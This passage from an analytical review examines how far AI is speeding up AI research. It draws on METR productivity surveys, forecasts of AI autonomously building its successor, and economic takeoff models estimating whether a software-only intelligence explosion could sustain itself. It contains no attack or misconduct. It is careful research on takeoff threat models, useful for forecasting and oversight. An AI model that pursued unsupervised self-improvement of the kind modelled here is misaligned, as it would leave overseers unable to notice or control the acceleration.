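- **Months:** How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- **Copies:** If your team had to replace you with people exactly like you but without AI, how many would it need to hire?
- **Fraction:** This question asked for a fraction of value, and METR intended the answer to be roughly the inverse of the answer in months.

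When AI changes which tasks people choose, as in METR's second trial, the increase in speed differs from the increase in value. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website in a tenth of a working week, when building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, or three weeks. Even if AI helped with nothing else, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 weeks without it. But if the website is worth twice as much as the academic's usual work in the same time, the value of the week's work has risen by only 10%.

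The survey's answers on value are closer to researcher uplift than its answers on speed are. With the exponent of 0.55 on research labour that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times would make research 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. This estimate assumes that the survey's answers apply at leading laboratories, though few respondents were researchers at one. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is closer to the survey's answer on speed, and METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys were thinking about speed.

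Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two others. It thought a fifth person's agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that the value had risen less than the quantity. It didn't have enough information to judge the last two.

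METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew how badly developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. They may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. In an earlier analysis of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. It treated those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

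Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in METR's trial believed in a similar gain around then, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, so its respondents may have been right. But the developers' similar, mistaken estimate is a reason not to treat agreement between surveys as confirmation.

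The answers were only moderately consistent with one another. Those given in months and those given as a fraction should have been about equivalent, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected respondents to give a higher number for copies than for months, because people working in parallel have to coordinate, but respondents didn't clearly do so. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

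The median respondent would have given up an estimated 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large gain from the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries, some people named more than their entire pay, and employers rather than employees receive most of the value of faster work.

### Forecasts of faster progress

Published forecasts of automated research seem to disagree more than they do, partly because they cover different events.

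| Forecaster | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experts in AI forecasting, 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in two years as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024 | Before 2029 | 20% (median) |
| 10 superforecasters, 2025 | The same | Before 2029 | 8% (median) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement | End of 2028 | Over 60% |

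The first two come from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Effective compute combines growth in training compute with improvements in software. It measures how much more compute an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer one with the methods they had at the time.

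METR calls this a threefold acceleration, but if training compute kept growing at its usual rate, software progress would have to speed up about sixfold to produce it. Historically, training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency 2.7-fold, so effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year. Tripling that pace, measured in doublings, means growth of about 1,800-fold a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold, software efficiency would have to grow about 400-fold a year, which is six times as many doublings as before. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, well short of threefold, though it used a different measure and starting period.

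The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, but a median of eight answers can also stay almost the same when individual answers change a lot. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. In that case, they disagreed about whether full automation would lead to much faster progress, which is the step missing from Good's argument.

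The third forecast, from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concerns only automation. He gives "a likely chance (60%+)" of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) defines this as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The forecast could therefore come true even if laboratories kept employing researchers, and even if r were 0.7 and each improvement took longer than the last. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the event as a model "fully training its successor", which could mean merely that AI carries out a training run that people designed.

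Clark also gives a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, and bases his case mainly on benchmark trends. Those trends are good evidence that AI is becoming more useful for research, but weaker evidence of when it could work without people, because agents do much worse on a laboratory's everyday tasks than on benchmarks. Eli Lifland's 30% is for another event, AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, whenever that year begins.

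The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who regularly answer new questions. The fourth round, on AI research, was meant to elicit views on whether AI's help with its own development would lead to an explosion of capabilities. In a later round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. This need not contradict Clark, because the panel's definition requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could build its successor long before it met that standard.

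Small differences in wording misled even the Forecasting Research Institute, which revised its report on the panel's first results after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted a question. The question asked people to predict how others would judge AI progress, not how likely they thought each outcome was.

### How far to trust expert opinion

People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work and underestimate how quickly it will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of Owen's participants seem to have underestimated it too. Greenblatt, who studies the subject closely, also expected a much smaller speedup in 2026 than METR found at Anthropic.

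These mistakes affect different estimates, so they don't cancel out. The first is a reason to adjust reports of current uplift downward. It also affects models of the whole feedback loop, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from engineers' reported uplift. The second is a reason to expect particular abilities sooner than the median expert does. But faster progress on benchmarks doesn't establish that r is high or that labour can replace experiments, so it is only a weak reason to raise the 20% and 8% forecasts.

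Researchers are most reliable about work they do every day. Participants in all three interview studies separated engineering from choosing ideas, and later data from the laboratories show the same division. None of the participants had worked with hundreds of times more research labour, so their estimates of what it would achieve are closer to guesses. METR (2026) tried to make such a future more concrete with a two-hour role-play, in which three of its researchers played themselves working with imaginary AI systems that could do tasks that take a person about 200 hours. METR expected such systems to be possible between March and September 2027. Such an exercise can reveal bottlenecks that people overlook when they answer a survey, but three people from one organisation are too few to support a general estimate.

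METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and put the questions to managers or people who study productivity. It also wants to survey the same people again. The median respondent expected AI to raise the value of their work by a factor of 2.5 by March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier. A repeat survey could show whether respondents report that gain, but not whether their reports are accurate. METR also suggests taking away some participants' AI tools for a month. This could provide better evidence if employers also measured how much useful work those participants did without the tools.

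## Calibrated models that combine the evidence

Most takeoff models, like the interviews about a fully automated laboratory, start from full automation. Forethought, for example, asked what would happen on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. Two papers from autumn 2026 start instead from research that AI has only partly automated, so they can use current data. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration. In October, Tadepalli found that the conditions for a software-only intelligence explosion held in about half of his simulations. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate describes the loop as it has worked so far, while Tadepalli's result describes it after AI has taken over most of the work, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

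### Three links in the loop

In the general condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three links in the feedback loop multiply to more than 1:

r · ε_R · ε_C > 1

Here r is the returns to software research. ε_R is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and ε_C is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

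The calibration sets r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treats each extra point as the same proportional gain. Epoch AI's data imply an ε_C of about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With these values, ε_R must be above 1/6.5, so each ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

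Suppose software becomes twice as efficient and AI gains 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort doubles too, which at r = 1 is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If each point adds 9%, effort rises by only about half, and the next doubling takes longer.

The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute on ECI scores, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect. This may overstate the effect of software when the stock of chips is fixed, because many past software gains grew with the size of training runs. In the extreme case they describe, better software stops helping beyond a limit set by the available training compute.

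### How strong the loop has been

The link from capability to research effort is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. They assumed that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025, at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

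At 9%, the three links multiply to 0.56. If chips and human labour stayed fixed and λ were 1, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before. Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

The 9% is probably too high for two reasons. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. It is also a gain in labour productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of 0.55, the value Kwa takes from Greenblatt, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort only 2.1-fold.

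The next table repeats the calculation for lower estimates of researcher uplift, from about 1.5 to 3, the range that fits the mid-2026 evidence. The last column shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be to reach the threshold.

| Researcher uplift over 16 ECI points | Weight on labour | Rise in research effort per point | Strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9% | 1.8 times |
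| 4 | 0.55 | 5% | 3.2 times |
| 2.5 | 0.55 | 3% | 4.9 times |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.4% | 11 times |

Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. In this model, his range corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.6 to 2.4, which is quite plausible. METR's later estimate that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast also points to roughly 3% per point if we treat it as a rise in research effort. Todd likewise concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

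The loop could recently have become much stronger than its average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing. If research effort rose 1.3-fold over the first eight points and threefold over the last eight, for a fourfold rise overall, the recent figure would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold. But with an uplift of 2.5 and a weight of 0.55 on labour, the figure would be only 6% even if the entire gain came in the last eight points.

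Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the same link, based on spending. They treat one ECI point as equivalent to some percentage increase in AI workers, and multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. An older study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute implies that one point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more workers. At 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on AI workers to reach the threshold. At 15%, it would fall slightly short even if it spent the whole budget on them.

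Companies don't publish that share. If it were 10%, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, close to the values in the lower rows of the table. The agreement is only weak support, because the 15–30% range combines studies of different tasks and older models. It also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can replace a better one.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, r is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their own estimate of 9%. With the 1.5-fold yearly gain found in small training runs, the threshold rises above 40%. Research effort may also have grown faster recently as laboratories ran more AI agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

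In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is good evidence that AI's reported help had not yet made the loop self-sustaining, but weak evidence about how far away that point is.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An ECI score measures AI capability as one quantity. When Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Software progress could therefore accelerate without AI improving any faster at most other work.

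Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if software gains keep carrying over to them. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by 15% but reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 19%. Software progress then accelerates, while growth in broad capabilities slows by about 7% with each doubling.

A narrow acceleration could happen if AI learned to optimize algorithms from automatic scores but needed scarce real-world data to learn other skills. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, and expect it mainly in software, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems.

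The separation may not last. An AI system that was good only at optimization might discover how models could learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help with tasks that have no clear score. But if such discoveries require research taste that AI lacks, the narrow loop could run for some time without producing them. The "growth spurts" discussed earlier would then end before progress spread to other skills.

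### Two conditions for partly automated research

Tadepalli instead divides AI's contribution into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute). An AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

The model uses the law of motion from the start of the reference, except that A now stands for the general level of AI technology. As A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies, X, grows in proportion to A^η. With α for the share of tasks AI can do and L for human labour, research input R can never exceed either of two ceilings:

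R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first ceiling is the total supply of human and AI labour. The second is the amount of research the laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour if people still had to do the remaining tasks. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is σ, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1. At σ = 0, automating half the tasks can at most double research, because people can put twice as much time into the other half. At his baseline of 0.61, plentiful output on the automated tasks partly makes up for limited output on the others, and the limit is about sixfold.

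In the long run, R grows as fast as the lower ceiling allows. The first ceiling grows in proportion to A^η and the second in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). By the law of motion, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if both of these hold:

Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency and capability conditions must both hold, because exceeding one doesn't make up for missing the other. If only the efficiency condition holds, a laboratory has more and more AI labour for the automated tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do almost all the tasks, but the same chips are spread over more of them and the supply of AI labour grows too slowly.

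In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation. Some tasks always remain for people, but their share can shrink fast enough that they never stop the acceleration.

### Estimating the two returns

Both returns are ratios of growth rates. Efficiency returns equal 1.07, Tadepalli's historical estimate of r. That estimate pools four rates of software progress and gives half the weight to how fast the cost of running models that reach a fixed score has fallen.

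Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizons. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how researchers' working hours divide between short and long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for people. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

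The estimates are very uncertain, so he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from a range for each input.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%.

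The median for capability is well below the baseline because the baseline uses favourable values from the ranges for σ and the distribution of task lengths. The evidence on task lengths is especially thin because it comes from 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions, only 15 of which took more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, lowers the baseline capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

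### What the 49% leaves out

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Small choices also push the result across the threshold. Leaving out one of the four efficiency rates, the 9% yearly gain that doesn't depend on the size of training runs, raises efficiency returns to about 1.26. Counting growth in experiment compute as part of research input, which he does only at one end of a range, lowers them to 0.80.

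The model otherwise leaves out experiment compute, and including it could change the result a great deal. In the earlier example, where labour and experiments had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, r had to exceed 2. A rough calculation from Tadepalli's ranges puts efficiency returns above 2 in fewer than one draw in ten. That threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu include experiment compute but assume AI that perfectly replaces human researchers, so neither paper covers partly automated research with scarce experiments.

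The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose experiments better than any person. It includes superhuman research taste only as an efficiency gain on a task people already do. Some fast forecasts depend on this kind of improvement, so the omission could make an intelligence explosion look less likely than it is.

The capability estimate assumes that METR's time horizons track the research tasks AI can do. The calculation uses only the horizons' growth rate, so a constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't affect it. But Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks barely changed from January to July 2026. If horizons on real research stopped growing, capability returns would fall to zero. That seems unlikely because OpenAI's later figures show agents completing many more long tasks by October. At the baseline values, capability returns would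 stay above 1 if horizons doubled about every 15 months.

### When AI revenue pays for more chips

Both calculations hold compute fixed, but better AI can also bring in money for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) work out the conditions for acceleration when several feedback loops like this operate together. They build a matrix of how strongly each input adds to the growth of every other input, and its dominant eigenvalue has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Loops that are too weak to produce acceleration on their own can therefore produce it together.

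Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI by adding up three contributions: the software loop, extra income spent on training compute and data, and extra income spent on compute for experiments and AI workers. The income can be the whole economy's or a single AI company's.

A rough example shows how much the economic loops could add. Suppose a company's revenue triples in a year in which its models gain 15 ECI points, so each point brings about 7% more revenue, and spending on chips rises in proportion. With the values used above and a weight of 0.45 on research compute, the three contributions are:

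| Contribution | Strength |
|---|---|
| Software loop, with a fourfold researcher uplift | 0.31 |
| Revenue that buys training compute | 0.48 |
| Revenue that buys research compute | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 |

The software loop alone is far below the threshold here, but the total is right at it. The two economic contributions are probably too high, because revenue also grows when customers find more uses for existing models, rapid buying can push up chip prices, and much of the money that laboratories spend comes from investors rather than customers. Todd adds that Anthropic drove much of the recent acceleration in AI revenue, and that its growth might slow to the field's pace now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

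Economic loops are also slower than software loops, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their main calibration. A laboratory can put a better algorithm to use within weeks, but it can't build a data centre that fast. They note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that relied on economic loops would give outsiders more time to notice it than a software-only intelligence explosion would.

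### Why the two results differ

The two models use almost the same value for the returns to research, 1 and 1.07. They differ mainly in how much AI adds to research effort.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Period described | Since early 2025 | The long run, when AI does most research |
| AI's effect on research | Estimated from staff reports | Follows from the tasks AI can do and the compute they take |
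| Missing from the main estimate | Savings from cheaper AI workers; economic loops | Experiment compute; superhuman research taste; economic loops |
| Result | 0.56 of the strength needed | Efficiency 1.07, capability 3.45; both conditions met in 49% of draws |

In Tadepalli's model, too, the loop can start out weak. If people supply 90 units of research labour and AI supplies 10, on tasks that either could do, doubling AI's efficiency raises the total by only 10%. Once AI supplies 90 of the 100 units, the same doubling raises the total by 90%. A laboratory could therefore be well below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate and still meet both of Tadepalli's conditions later.

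His conditions also describe what happens as technology improves without limit. They don't show how long the weak early phase would last, or whether software would reach its physical limits first. If it did, the acceleration would be short or absent even if both conditions were met.

Part of the gap arises because the falling cost of running AI is central to Tadepalli's efficiency condition but left out of the 15% threshold. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop in which cheaper inference supplies more AI workers, and show that it could cause acceleration even when the main loop is too weak to do so. They think this second loop is currently weak, because METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun gained little from spending beyond a few thousand dollars. That is only one contest, on code that people had already improved many times, so extra AI workers may well be more useful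 elsewhere.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published shortly before these two models, raises a different problem that applies to both. It argues that infinite growth in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because those models neglect the time each round of AI improvement takes. For example, if each generation of AI takes a month to build and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and so on, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, any self-sustaining acceleration reaches infinity in finite time. An explosion is still possible under this objection, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly laboratories can train and test new models as well as on whether returns exceed 1.

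### Which measurements would help most

Tadepalli calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold would disappear if researchers learned the exact value of one input.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | 11% |
| Tail index for task lengths (lower means more long tasks) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
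| σ between research tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% | 1% |
| Doubling time of time horizons | 131 days | 107 to 161 | Less than 1% |

Learning all the inputs except efficiency would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The ranking depends on the ranges. Time horizons come last because their range covers only how precisely METR measured their growth, not whether time horizons represent research at a laboratory. Experiment compute has no row, so the table can't show the value of learning how well labour replaces experiments. The case for measuring efficiency is still strong, since published rates differ by a factor of ten and every estimate of r needs such a rate.

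Cunningham and colleagues think the most useful measurement would be how much a more capable model adds to total research output. They suggest a randomized trial that compares models with each other rather than AI with no AI. METR ran a small pilot of this kind on a fixed research task, in which people with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. If that gain applied to all research labour, with a weight of 0.55, it would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were at most about two ECI points apart. A longer trial would also need to cover choosing and interpreting experiments.

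Efficiency would be easier to measure, at least for a laboratory. The laboratory could keep a fixed set of past research tasks, run each new model on them, and record how much inference compute the model needed to reach the same quality of result. It would also have to report each model's training compute, so that others could tell whether a gain came from better software or from more training compute.
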